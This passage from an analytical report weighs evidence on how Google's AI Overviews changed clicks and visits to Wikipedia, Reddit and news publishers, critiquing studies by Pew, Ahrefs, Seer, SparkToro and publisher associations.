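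Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Referral counts combine all search engines and don't measure how long visitors stayed or what they learned. They can also miss visitors whose browser or app doesn't pass on where they came from. However, flaws like these would create a false effect only if they grew worse around May 2024 for English but not for German or French. Referrals are also what publishers say they are losing, so they are sensible to count.

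### How 5 percent fits with 38 percent

The Wikipedia estimate is far smaller than the 38 percent effect per affected search in Agarwal and Sen's experiment because it covers all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from people who had no overviews. The two are related roughly like this:

*fall in search visits = share of readers who had overviews × Google's share of their searches × trigger rate × effect per affected search*

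About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, and about 90 percent of searches use Google. With an effect of 38 percent, a 5 percent fall requires

*trigger rate = 0.05 ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 × 0.38) = 37%*

If only Americans had AI overviews, the overviews must have appeared on more than a third of the searches that would have led to Wikipedia.

That looks too high for 2024. Similarweb's figures, which Liu cites, put the rate for all US searches at 15 percent as late as mid-2025. The rate could be different for searches that lead to Wikipedia, because overviews appear more often on questions. Fortune (2025) reported that the Pew Research Center had found overviews on 60 percent of searches beginning with a question word and 8 percent of searches of one or two words. If all searches leading to Wikipedia were one of these two kinds, 56 percent would have to be questions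 to reach the required rate. This seems unlikely, because many people get to Wikipedia by typing a name.

But Americans were not the only English readers with overviews for long. Google launched them in the United Kingdom and India on 15 August 2024, and in more than 100 countries and territories on 28 October. Suppose that the August launches raised the share of English Wikipedia's readers who had overviews from 40 to 60 percent, and the October launches raised it to 90 percent. These two shares are guesses, but they show how much the later launches matter:

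| Launches counted | Average share of readers with overviews, May–December 2024 | Trigger rate needed for a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| United States, treated as covering the whole period | 40% | 37% |
| United States and August launches | 49% | 30% |
| United States, August and October launches | 57% | 26% |

The effect per affected search could also be larger for Wikipedia, which often ranks at or near the top of the results. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first organic result lost almost half its clicks. An effect of 48 percent would lower the required rate in the last row to about 20 percent, close to the 18 percent that Pew measured across all searches in March 2025.

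A loss of 5 percent is therefore plausible, but only if much of it came late in 2024. This can be tested by checking whether the gap between English and the other languages widened after August and again in November. If the gap reached its full size in May and stayed there, something other than overviews probably caused it.

The same formula gives reason to doubt the Japanese comparison. From May to July 2024, only the United States had overviews by default. Even if one had appeared on every American search that led to Wikipedia, an effect of 38 percent would have cut English search visits by 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.38, or about 14 percent, which is less than the estimated fall of 16.5 percent. If overviews appeared at a realistic rate, they could explain only a fraction of that fall.

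The 2024 estimate is also out of date. If 90 percent of Wikipedia's English-language readers have overviews and 43 percent of their searches show one, as in the United States in mid-2026, the formula gives a fall of about 13 percent. This is a projection, and overviews may appear in a smaller share of searches in other countries. Still, the spread of overviews since 2024 has probably increased Wikipedia's loss considerably.

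### Reddit's comments

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, where people post questions, links or stories and others comment. Google's rules keep overviews from citing sexually explicit material, although ordinary search results can include it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare 70,683 general communities, which overviews can cite, with 34,329 devoted mainly to adult or sensitive material, which overviews can't cite. They checked by hand that overviews followed this rule.

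The study used a public archive to track every community daily from January 2024 to July 2025. It dates the launch to 15 August 2024, when AI overviews expanded beyond the United States and so became available to most of Reddit's users.

| Daily average per community | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, general communities | 105.4 | 114.5 |
| Comments, excluded communities | 32.3 | 28.8 |
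| Commenters, general communities | 53.6 | 60.0 |
| Commenters, excluded communities | 13.0 | 12.7 |

General Reddit communities gained 9.2 comments a day, while the excluded ones lost 3.4. The difference of 12.6 comments equals 12.0 percent of the general communities' earlier average. The number of commenters rose by 12.4 percent on the same basis, so the growth seems to have come from more people commenting rather than from the same people commenting more.

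This model is additive, like the one behind the 15 percent figure for Wikipedia. On Reddit, however, a proportional comparison of the same averages would give a larger gain in comments, about 22 percent, so the choice of model can't explain why the result is positive.

A more serious worry is that the two kinds of community might have diverged even without the launch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the effect on comments would lose statistical significance if later departures from parallel trends were more than 30 percent as large as the biggest one before the launch. For commenters, the limit is 50 percent. Those margins are small for a period of almost a year.

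Reddit communities drift apart for reasons unrelated to AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared informational communities with hobby communities around the launch of ChatGPT, then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates. It found that the groups had been diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates comparable to every published estimate of its effect. General and explicit communities are a different pair, but they could easily diverge too. Zhang and colleagues ran placebo tests at three earlier dates and found no false gain, but each test covered only 30 days on either side of its date, too short a period to detect slow drift.

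The results for small communities add to the doubt. The gain in comments was 10 percent in the largest quarter of communities and about 50 percent in the smallest quarter. A mid-sized community, with about three comments a day, gained two more. Zhang and colleagues think overviews lead people to good communities they would never have found. That is possible, but the sample includes only communities that were active in December 2023, and some of those would have become less active whatever Google did. If small explicit communities lose activity faster than small general ones, the comparison would show the same pattern. A change in Google's ordinary ranking that favored general communities would also look like an effect of overviews.

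The evidence makes it unlikely that overviews caused a sharp fall in discussion on Reddit. Whether they caused the increase is much less certain.

### Why Reddit might gain while Wikipedia loses

Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by what people want from each site. A summary can fully answer "What is the capital of France?", but someone who asks "What is it like to live in Paris?" may want to read several people's experiences and reply to them. For the second person, an overview that mentions a Reddit thread is more likely to promote the thread than replace it. Citations alone cannot explain the difference, because Wikipedia is also among the sites that overviews cite most.

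To test this, they had one of Google's language models sort the communities into two groups by whether a reader could get most of the value without comments or interaction. Communities built around experience and discussion gained 17.6 comments a day, compared with 7.7 in communities built around facts. The pattern fits their explanation, but these are absolute gains, so the ratio would overstate the difference if discussion communities were larger to begin with. The factual communities gained comments too, so the type of content can't be the whole reason that Reddit and Wikipedia moved in opposite directions.

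The two studies also measure different things. The Reddit study counts comments, but most people who read Reddit never comment. Overviews could take away many readers who wanted a quick answer and still bring in a smaller number who join the discussion, so comments could rise while visits fell. The Reddit result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments that found fewer clicks.

Reddit also licenses its content to Google. That income doesn't depend on clicks, so Reddit can benefit from a summary that would lose another site an advertising view. The deal might also help Google find and cite Reddit's newest discussions, but Zhang and colleagues saw no jump in commenting around the time of the deal. Most websites have no such deal, so Reddit is a poor guide to how they will fare.

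Any gain may also be temporary. When Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025, they found that the gain in discussion communities shrank from about 17 extra comments a day to fewer than 5 after Google's conversational AI Mode launched worldwide that August. The gain in factual communities fell from about 8 to 5. They argue that AI Mode can supply the detail that people used to look for on Reddit. If so, Reddit gained because overviews were incomplete, and better answers would remove the benefit. But AI Mode is optional, and many people would have to have switched to it quickly for the discussion communities to lose almost three quarters of their gain within about four months. Other changes at Google or Reddit could have contributed.

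### Whether fewer visits mean less new content

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so lost visits don't cost it ad income, but in the long run they could mean fewer new volunteers to write and correct its articles. Volunteers generally start out as readers, and someone who reads a summary on Google's page sees no "edit" button and may not even know which article the text came from. Existing volunteers might also write less if they think fewer people will read their work. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite X. Zhang and F. Zhu's (2011) study of a natural experiment at Chinese Wikipedia as evidence that a change in the size of the audience or community can affect the incentive to contribute.

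If the number of new contributors fell in proportion to search visits, a 5 percent drop in visits would mean about 5 percent fewer new contributors from search. The actual loss could be smaller, because people keen enough to edit an encyclopedia may be the least likely to stop at a summary. The loss could also grow over time, since fewer volunteers would produce less for others to improve and discuss.

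The clearest evidence of falling contributions comes from studies of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), who found that questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but no comparable one on Reddit. They attribute the difference to stronger social ties among Reddit's users. Overviews differ from chatbots, though, because they mostly replace reading an existing answer rather than asking a question in public. An unasked question is a loss to later readers only if nobody had answered it before.

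On Reddit, even the effect of chatbots is hard to find. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* compares 26 informational communities with 90 hobby communities of similar size, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. The largest apparent fall was 18 percent, in communities for idle curiosity, and it matched a trend already under way. The increase in AI-written posts was too small to hide a fall in human posts as large as those earlier studies had reported for Reddit. The share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby communities, and hiding even the smallest of those reported declines would have taken 5.1 points.

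The main direct evidence on overviews is the Reddit study by Zhang and colleagues, which found more comments but no clear change in the number of new posts. This is mildly reassuring, because comments are often the most useful part of a thread. However, the study doesn't show whether the extra comments were worth reading.

Nobody has yet reported whether the Wikipedia articles that lost the most search visits also received fewer edits or attracted fewer new editors. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so researchers could repeat the comparison of English with German and French using edits instead of visits. They might need several years of data, because articles take time to become outdated after readers leave. The results would apply mainly to sites that rely on volunteers. Newspapers pay their reporters, so fewer visits can reduce what they publish by reducing their income.

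## Browsing panels and click-rate trackers

The experiments followed about 2,000 volunteers. Most figures in public arguments about AI Overviews come from larger datasets that polling organizations and marketing companies collect without changing what anyone sees. Browsing panels record which pages people open, and click-rate trackers record how often people click a result that Google has shown them. These sources cover many more searches and go back further than the experiments, but Google decides which searches get an overview, and it doesn't choose them at random. Estimates of the resulting fall in clicks range from nothing to nearly 60 percent.

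### What Pew's panel did after searching

The best-known panel figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used a month of browsing records from 900 American adults. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the same data more fully. The polling company Ipsos recruited the panel by sampling home addresses, so the panel should represent the country better than online volunteers would.

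In March 2025, the panel made 91,121 visits to Google results pages. The records contained the addresses of those pages but not their contents, so Pew's researchers ran the same searches again in April to see which ones produced an overview. They inferred what panel members had done on each results page from the next page those members opened.

| What people did next | Overview | No overview |
|---|---|---|
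| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the overview | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

A session counted as ended when the person left the browser for at least five seconds. Some of those people had presumably found their answer, and others had given up or been interrupted. Most of the remaining visits led to another Google page or to a site that wasn't among the results.

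The click rate fell from 15 to 8 percent, a 47 percent decline. If clicks inside the overview are included, it fell from 15 to 9 percent, a 40 percent decline, which is almost exactly what the experiments found. The agreement is partly luck, because some errors in Pew's method overstate the decline and others understate it.

Pew repeated the searches weeks later, so some pages it labelled as having an overview would not have had one in March, and vice versa. These errors make the two groups look more alike than they were, which shrinks the measured gap in click rates. The method also missed many clicks because it counted a click only if the same link appeared in the repeated search. That may help explain why only 15 percent of visits without an overview led to a click, compared with about half of all searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment when overviews were hidden. Missed clicks distort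 the comparison only if they were more common on one kind of page.

### Selection by query type

Selection bias can make AI overviews seem to reduce clicks more than they do. The overviews appear mostly on questions, which tend to draw fewer clicks anyway, so simply comparing searches with and without them mixes the effect of the summary with the effect of the type of query.

Suppose people search for 500 questions and 500 names of companies or websites. Without overviews, the questions would yield 40 clicks per 100 searches and the names 60. Google shows overviews for 300 of the questions and 50 of the names.

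| | Searches | Clicks if overviews have no effect | Clicks if overviews remove 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an overview | 350 | 150 (43 per 100) | 90 (26 per 100) |
| Without an overview | 650 | 350 (54 per 100) | 350 (54 per 100) |
| Apparent fall | | 20% | 52% |

In the first case, overviews appear to cut clicks by a fifth although they have no effect. In the second, a real cut of 40 percent looks like 52 percent. Comparing questions only with questions, and names only with names, would give the right answer in both cases.

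How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of search are. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment in early 2026, click rates for the two kinds differed by only 8 percent with overviews hidden. Selection was probably stronger when Pew collected its data, because Google was then showing overviews on a narrower range of queries. Semrush's *AI Overviews Study* (2025) classified 91 percent of the search terms that triggered overviews in January 2025 as informational, meaning the person wanted to learn something. By October, the share had fallen to 57 percent.

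### What Pew's model controlled for

Chapekis and colleagues tried to remove the effect of query type with a logistic regression, a model of the odds that a visit leads to a click. It accounts for whether the query begins with a question word, whether it contains both a noun and a verb, and how many words it has. It also allows for the fact that some people click more than others. The estimates are

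*log-odds of a click = the person's usual level − 0.68 × overview − 0.15 × question + 0.04 × noun and verb − 0.01 × words + overview × (0.12 × question + 0.12 × noun and verb + 0.02 × words)*

where *words* is the length of the query and each of the other terms equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't.

The coefficients on questions confirm that selection is real. Without an overview, questions had about 14 percent lower odds of a click than similar queries that weren't questions, and about 41 percent higher odds of ending the session.

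The terms in brackets show how the link between overviews and clicks varies with the query. For a two-word query that isn't a question, the odds of a click are 47 percent lower with an overview, which is close to the raw gap. For a ten-word question containing a noun and a verb, the odds are only 21 percent lower, perhaps because a paragraph of text rarely settles a complicated question. If the click rate without an overview were 15 percent in both cases, it would be about 8.5 percent with one for the short query and 12 percent for the long question. Overviews were most common on long questions, so the raw gap may exaggerate the loss on a typical search with an overview. But of the three terms in brackets, only the one for length is clearly distinguishable from chance, so the figure for long questions is rough.

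These controls account for the form of a query but not its purpose. "Taylor Swift age" and "Taylor Swift tickets" both have three words and aren't phrased as questions, but a summary can satisfy only the first. Chapekis and colleagues therefore make no causal claim.

### How Ahrefs arrived at 58 percent

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, produced the most widely quoted estimate from a click-rate tracker. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, compared 150,000 keywords (search terms) that triggered an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational keywords that did not. The click rates came from Search Console, Google's reporting tool for website owners, and covered only desktop searches. For each group, Law compared the top result's average click rate with the rate two years earlier, before overviews were a default feature.

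| Click-through rate of the top result | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords with an overview in 2025 | 0.073 | 0.016 | −78% |
| Keywords without one | 0.076 | 0.039 | −49% |

Law assumed that, without overviews, both groups would have fallen by the same proportion:

*expected rate = 0.073 × (0.039 ÷ 0.076) = 0.037*

The actual rate of 0.016 is 58 percent below that, using the unrounded figures. This is a proportional difference-in-differences, like the main Wikipedia estimate, and it handles selection much better than a plain comparison. The two groups had nearly the same click rate in 2023, so the overview keywords had not always attracted fewer clicks.

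Ahrefs misstated the result in a press release, *New Research* (2026), which said that of every 100 clicks that once went to top-ranking sites, "Google now keeps 58". By Ahrefs' own figures, 100 clicks in 2023 would have fallen to 51 by 2025 even without overviews, and they actually fell to 22. Overviews therefore account for the loss of about 30 of the original 100 clicks, or 58 percent of the clicks that would otherwise have remained.

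### Why keywords without overviews also lost half their clicks

The comparison group's click rate fell from 0.076 to 0.039. This drop is almost as striking as the main result, and nobody has fully explained it. Law attributes it to other features that answer queries on the results page, such as featured snippets, maps and news boxes. These features had been spreading for years, so it would be surprising if they had suddenly halved the click rate in two years.

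Part of the fall probably comes from a data error. A click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, the number of times a result is shown. According to Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*, a logging fault made impressions inaccurate from 13 May 2025 to 27 April 2026 but did not affect clicks. Search Engine Land's *Google is fixing a Search Console bug that inflated impression counts* reported that the fault inflated the counts, which makes click rates look too low. Law's December 2025 data come from this period.

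The fault can't be the whole explanation, however. Law's *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%*, an earlier Ahrefs study, compared March 2024 with March 2025, before the fault began. The click rate for keywords without overviews had already fallen by 45 percent, from 0.056 to 0.031. Some of those keywords may have shown overviews at other times, since a keyword can gain or lose its overview from month to month. People who have become used to finding answers on the results page might also click less on all searches. In either case, overviews would have caused some of the decline in the comparison group, and the method would understate their effect.

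If the fault inflated impressions equally in both groups, it doesn't affect the 58 percent estimate, but if it inflated them more for overview keywords, the estimate is too high. Search Console also didn't separate links inside an overview from ordinary results, so some of the "top results" in the data could have been source links, which people rarely click.

The fairest comparison for Ahrefs' estimate is the 48 percent fall that Agarwal and Sen found for the top organic link when the overview came first. That fall is about ten points smaller than Ahrefs' estimate for almost the same date. The logging fault alone could explain the difference if it had inflated impressions by about 24 percent more on overview keywords than on the others. Google hasn't said how large the fault was.

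The experiment's average of 38 percent covers clicks on every outside link, so it should be lower than a figure for the top result. Ahrefs estimated that losses shrink further down the page, from 51 percent for the second result to 33 percent for the fifth and 19 percent for the tenth.

Semrush, another seller of search-marketing software, got a very different result when it tracked keywords that had no overview in May 2025 but had one in October. The share of searches for those keywords that ended without a click fell slightly, from 33.75 to 31.53 percent. Semrush had no comparison group for this test, so the fall doesn't show that overviews did no harm. Anything else that raised clicks between spring and autumn could have hidden a loss. The experiments are much stronger evidence because they compared people over the same weeks.

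### Seer's series and the recovery in early 2026

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tracks how often people click on its clients' pages. Its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands and 5.47 million queries from January 2025 to February 2026.

| Organic click-through rate | January 2025 | February 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with an overview | 3.19% | 3.56% | 1.31% | 2.33% | 2.36% |
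| Queries without one | 2.75% | 3.15% | 3.16% | 3.88% | 3.82% |

Queries with an overview had the higher rate in early 2025 because Seer labelled each query by its most recent results page and applied that label to every earlier month. Many queries in the first row therefore had no overview at the start. The table is best read as tracking two fixed groups of queries, one of which gradually gained overviews.

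Read this way, Seer's data allow the same calculation that Law made. If both groups had changed in proportion, the first group's click rate would have been 4.3 percent in February 2026. The actual rate was 45 percent lower. Comparing the two Januaries instead gives a gap of 48 percent. Both figures could be too low, because some of the queries already had overviews in early 2025, or too high, if the logging fault affected overview queries more.

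Seer had predicted that the click rate on queries with AI overviews would keep falling in 2026, but it rose by 80 percent in two months. The agency suggests that the worst may be over. Two months of data are weak evidence for that, especially since the rate also rose by a fifth on queries without overviews, and Seer says the change might be seasonal.

The preceding slump in click rate may also overstate the loss of visits. In October 2025, recorded impressions on informational queries where an overview cited the client's site doubled from 15.8 million to 33.1 million, while clicks stayed at about 400,000, so the click rate halved without a loss of visits. Seer thought that its clients might have earned more citations or that Google might have changed how it chose sources. The logging fault could also have contributed. But clicks fell by a quarter in November, so the rise in impressions doesn't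 explain the whole slump.

Individual clients strongly influence these averages. On informational queries, pages had a click rate of 3.35 percent when no overview appeared and 0.94 percent when an overview appeared without citing them, which is 72 percent lower. But one client supplied 47 percent of the impressions behind the lower figure. Without that client, the lower rate rises to 1.61 percent, and the gap shrinks to 52 percent.

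The same client also distorts the evidence behind Seer's advice to seek citations. Seer reports that cited pages had a click rate of 2.07 percent, 120 percent higher than uncited ones. Excluding the client from the uncited group reduces the gain to about 29 percent. Seer acknowledges that well-regarded brands are more likely to be cited, so some of the remaining gain may come from their reputation.

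Earlier editions of the study used fewer queries and gave different results. For September 2025, Seer Interactive first reported a click rate of 0.61 percent on queries with an overview, but the 2026 edition gives 2.14 percent for the same month. The earlier edition also found that clicks on queries without an overview had fallen by 41 percent in a year. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* calls the cause of that decline unclear. In the 2026 edition's larger sample, the click rate on queries without an overview rose slightly during 2025. The choice of clients may affect these results more than any change in how people search.

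### SparkToro's 68 percent

SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) reports that 68 percent of US Google searches in the first four months of the year ended without a click. The estimate comes from a panel run by Similarweb, a web-traffic data company. SparkToro counted clicks of any kind, including those on ads and on Google's own services, such as YouTube and Maps. The share of searches without a click to the open web is therefore higher, although the 68 percent figure is often described as that share. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* gives 232 clicks to the open web per 1,000 searches, while Search Engine Roundtable gives 276 for the same study. By either count, at least 72 percent of searches sent no visitor to the open web.

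The 68 percent also includes the 29 percent of searches that people followed with another search. Someone who rephrases a query and then clicks a result has made one zero-click search and one successful one. Excluding those intermediate searches lowers the zero-click share to 55 percent (39 of the remaining 71).

The zero-click share reflects how people use Google in general and doesn't isolate the effect of AI overviews. SparkToro put it at about 45 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in 2024. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches led to no outside click even when overviews were hidden.

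The rise of 7.5 points since 2024 is more relevant. The experiment found that an overview raises the chance of a zero-click search by 18 points. If overviews appear on a little over 20 percent of searches, as SparkToro says, they would explain about 4 of the 7.5 points. If they appear on 43 percent, Similarweb's figure for mid-2026, they could explain the whole rise.

But some of the rise may not be real, because SparkToro's 2024 figure came from a different panel, run by Datos, which Semrush owns. *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior* (Dombrowski, 2026) used Datos records from October 2024 to December 2025 and found a US zero-click rate of 66 percent on phones and about 49 percent on desktops. Weighting phones at two thirds, as SparkToro does, gives 60 percent, which is no higher than the 2024 figure. Within the Datos panel, which is almost entirely desktop,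 the worldwide rate rose by only 2.6 points over the 15 months. Nearly all of that rise came from fewer clicks on unpaid results, while clicks on ads did not change, as expected from the experiment.

Google rejects this kind of evidence. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that reports of decline relied on "flawed methodologies" and that the total number of clicks Google sends to websites was "relatively stable". The total could be stable even if each search led to fewer clicks, as long as the number of searches grew.

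### How the estimates compare with the experiments

| Estimate | Fall in clicks | Closest experimental figure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all ordinary results | 47% | 38% | Probably too large, because of selection |
| Ahrefs, top result | 58% | 48% | Probably too large, because of faulty impression counts |
| Seer, early 2025 to early 2026 | 45–48% | 38% | Could be either |
| Semrush, same keywords before and after | None | 38% | Too small, with no comparison group |

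The estimates that use a comparison group all indicate a large loss of clicks, but the experiments suggest that most of them overstate it by about ten percentage points. SparkToro's figure doesn't belong in the table because it doesn't isolate the effect of AI overviews.

Apart from Pew, every organization behind these estimates sells related products or services. Ahrefs and Semrush offer tools for tracking overviews, and both advertise them in their studies. Seer and iPullRank, the agency that published Dombrowski's analysis, sell advice on search. SparkToro sells audience-research software, and its co-founder Rand Fishkin is publishing a book called *Zero Click Marketing*. These companies benefit when clients believe that search has changed and that they need help. They can benefit without reporting large losses, as Semrush's result shows, but they have an incentive to use dramatic wording.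 Law wrote in February 2026 that overviews correlate with a 58 percent lower click rate. By May, Ahrefs was claiming in a press release that they "cost websites" 58 percent of their clicks, without mentioning the logging fault that Google had disclosed the month before.

Google has a much larger commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. It has complete records of searches and clicks but has not published the figures behind Reid's claim.

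## Publishers' traffic and income since 2024

Publishers can count the visits Google sends them, but they can't tell which visitors saw an AI Overview first. Their records show that search traffic fell sharply in 2025, by about a third across one large group of sites. Total traffic fell far less, and some publishers' income grew. Google's rankings, the use of chatbots and the news changed over the same period, so the records are better evidence of how much search traffic publishers lost than of why.

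### Chartbeat's figures

Chartbeat sells audience-tracking software to publishers, which lets it add up visits across their sites. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Chartbeat's figures for more than 2,500 websites. The figures include visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone apps that people read without searching.

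| Change in referrals up to November 2025 | Since November 2024 | Since May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Google search, worldwide | −33% | −21% |
| Google search, United States | −38% | −22% |
| Google Discover, worldwide | −21% | −18% |
| Google Discover, United States | −29% | −22% |

Search referrals fell 33% in the year to November 2025 but only 21% between May 2023 and November 2025, so they must have risen first. If referrals in May 2023 were 100, they were about 118 in November 2024 (79 ÷ 0.67) and 79 in November 2025. The same calculation for the United States gives 126 for November 2024, so American publishers received about a quarter more search visits six months after AI Overviews launched than a year before the launch.

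The US presidential election probably explains much of the November 2024 peak, so a comparison that starts there exaggerates the underlying decline. But the election can't easily explain the whole decline, because page views from Google search still fell 34 percent from December 2024 to December 2025, after the vote, according to Chartbeat figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

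Smaller sites lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell 60 percent at publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47 percent at those with up to 100,000 and 22 percent at larger ones. Axios suggests that well-known brands are better protected because more readers go to them directly. It doesn't say when Chartbeat measured the sites' size. If Chartbeat used traffic at the end of the period, a site that had lost most of its traffic would count as small because of that loss, which could explain part of the gap.

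Total page views across the network fell only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, a drop that Axios calls normal for a year with fewer elections. Direct visits, and clicks from one page to another on the same site, made up for some of the lost search traffic. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still supplied less than 1 percent of the page views from referrals.

### Two trade associations

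Digital Content Next, a US association of large publishers, collected figures from 19 of its roughly 40 members for eight weeks in May and June 2025. The median fall in Google search referrals from a year earlier was 10 percent overall, 7 percent for the 12 news companies and 14 percent for the other seven. Most members reported losses of between 1 and 25 percent, and the figure in the headline of Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* is the top of that range.

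The association's chief executive, Jason Kint, called the losses a direct consequence of AI Overviews, but the survey had no comparison group that could support this. Comparing the same weeks in two years removes most seasonal effects. It may also understate the total effect of overviews, because Google had already launched them in the United States by mid-May 2024, so the comparison mostly measures what changed as they spread.

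The UK's Association of Online Publishers commissioned a larger study, covering 147 websites owned by eight publishing groups. Its main measurement is a 7.1 percent fall in visits from Google's organic results between the first and second quarters of 2025. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, presents the results for the association and adds that page views from Google will halve by the third quarter of 2027 if the trend continues. That projection repeats the one measured fall for nine more quarters:

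*0.929<sup>9</sup> = 0.515*

One quarter is too little data for this projection. The study also compared winter with spring, so its results include seasonal changes. Visits to sports articles rose 37 percent and visits to travel articles 22 percent, while visits to business and finance articles fell 23 percent. Holiday planning and Britain's January tax deadline could account for some of these changes. When Reeves published the projection in July 2026, it implied that traffic had already fallen by another quarter since the study ended. The association could have checked this against its members' records, but Reeves gives no figures after June 2025.

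Visits to how-to guides fell by more than 20 percent and visits to news reports fell by 4 percent, while visits to opinion pieces rose by 4 percent and visits to product reviews barely changed. AI Overviews would produce this pattern if they mainly replaced visits for quick instructions, but so would chatbots, because people ask them the same kinds of question.

### What individual publishers lost

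DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that click-through rates fell by as much as 89 percent in 2025. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) takes the figure from a column in The Verge. It is the largest fall DMG reported, and it measures the share of people who clicked, not the number of visits. A publisher could see such a fall on a few search terms and lose little of its total traffic.

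The Daily Mail's averages are lower. According to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*, Carly Steven, the site's head of search, said in May 2025 that its click rate was normally 13 percent on desktops and 20 percent on phones. When an overview appeared at the top of the page, the rates were 5 and 7 percent, or 62 and 65 percent lower. If overviews appeared on a quarter of the searches that showed the site, a 65 percent cut on those searches would reduce its search clicks by about 16 percent. As with the click-rate trackers, searches with and without overviews may also differ in other ways.

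The Professional Publishers Association, a British magazine group, sent evidence to the same regulator. Digiday reports that in one extreme case, a member's click rate for a search on how to get rid of an insect fell 88 percent in a year, from 5.1 to 0.6 percent, although the page was still in Google's first page of results. Many of the association's brands reported smaller falls, of 10 to 25 percent, where their rankings were stable.

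Business Insider cut 21 percent of its staff in May 2025. Its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the company had to "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Claremont McKenna College reproduces. Similarweb estimated that the site's visits from organic search fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025. But overviews became a default feature only in May 2024, so they can't have caused any of the decline in the first 25 of those 36 months. The job cuts show how much damage a loss of search traffic can do, but the 55 percent figure is weak evidence of the effect of overviews.

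The Planet D, a travel blog founded in 2008, closed in 2025. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reports that the blog's traffic fell 90 percent after AI overviews arrived. AdExchanger reports in more detail that the blog lost half its traffic in the months after the launch, laid off staff and then lost another 90 percent. If the second fall applied to the remaining half, only 5 percent of the original traffic was left. The timing is more consistent with overviews being the cause than it is for Business Insider. However, a blog with fewer staff usually publishes less, which could have made the second fall worse. Changes in Google's ranking can also ruin a small site without any AI summary.

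Charleston Crafted, a home improvement blog, lost 70 percent of its traffic between March and May 2024. AdExchanger lists it among the victims of AI search, but it probably suffered from a change to Google's ranking system. Google made a major update to that system in March, and for most of the period it was only testing AI overviews on some US searches.

About seven weeks after Google's AI Overviews reached France in July 2026, Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the French newspaper Le Monde, said its audience had not dropped beyond the usual seasonal changes. He gave no separate figure for visits from Google, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*.

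A substantial loss of search visits could easily go unnoticed in Le Monde's total traffic. Apps supplied 36 percent of that traffic in August. Dreyfus said that search engines bring about half the visits to major news websites. If that holds for the other 64 percent of Le Monde's traffic, search supplies about 32 percent of the total. A French press alliance has cited an official estimate that overviews cut search traffic by 33 to 38 percent in other European countries. A loss that large would reduce Le Monde's total traffic by only 11 or 12 percent, which would be hard to notice over a summer.

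An executive at the Swiss newspaper Le Temps told mind Media (2026) that its click rate on news searches had fallen 40 percent since AI overviews arrived in March 2025, but that its total audience had stayed stable. Readers who open an app or type in a newspaper's address don't pass through Google, so a newspaper with many such readers can lose a large share of its search clicks without losing much of its audience.

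### Google's case

Google's fullest defense is an August 2025 post by Liz Reid, its head of search. She wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", after which the user doesn't quickly return to the results.

Reid credited both the growth in searches and the larger number of links on each results page. Someone looking up the date of the next full moon may not click anything, but Reid pointed out that Google had answered such questions directly for years. She argued that on most other topics, people read the overview and then click to learn more or buy something.

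She also accepted that some sites were losing traffic. She said people increasingly wanted forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand opinions, and that sites offering these were gaining traffic at the expense of others. She added that reports of a general collapse often relied on isolated examples or on declines that began before AI features existed. Her point about timing is fair for Business Insider and Charleston Crafted.

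But Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that Reid didn't explain what "relatively stable" means. A fall of 5 percent might qualify. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* adds that Google doesn't disclose how many searches lead to a click and how many end on its own page. Google also hasn't released click numbers by country or type of site, or click rates for similar searches with and without an overview.

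Agarwal and Sen's experiment did not support the claim about quality, and Helen Havlak, the publisher of The Verge, told Michigan Public that her site's data didn't show an improvement either.

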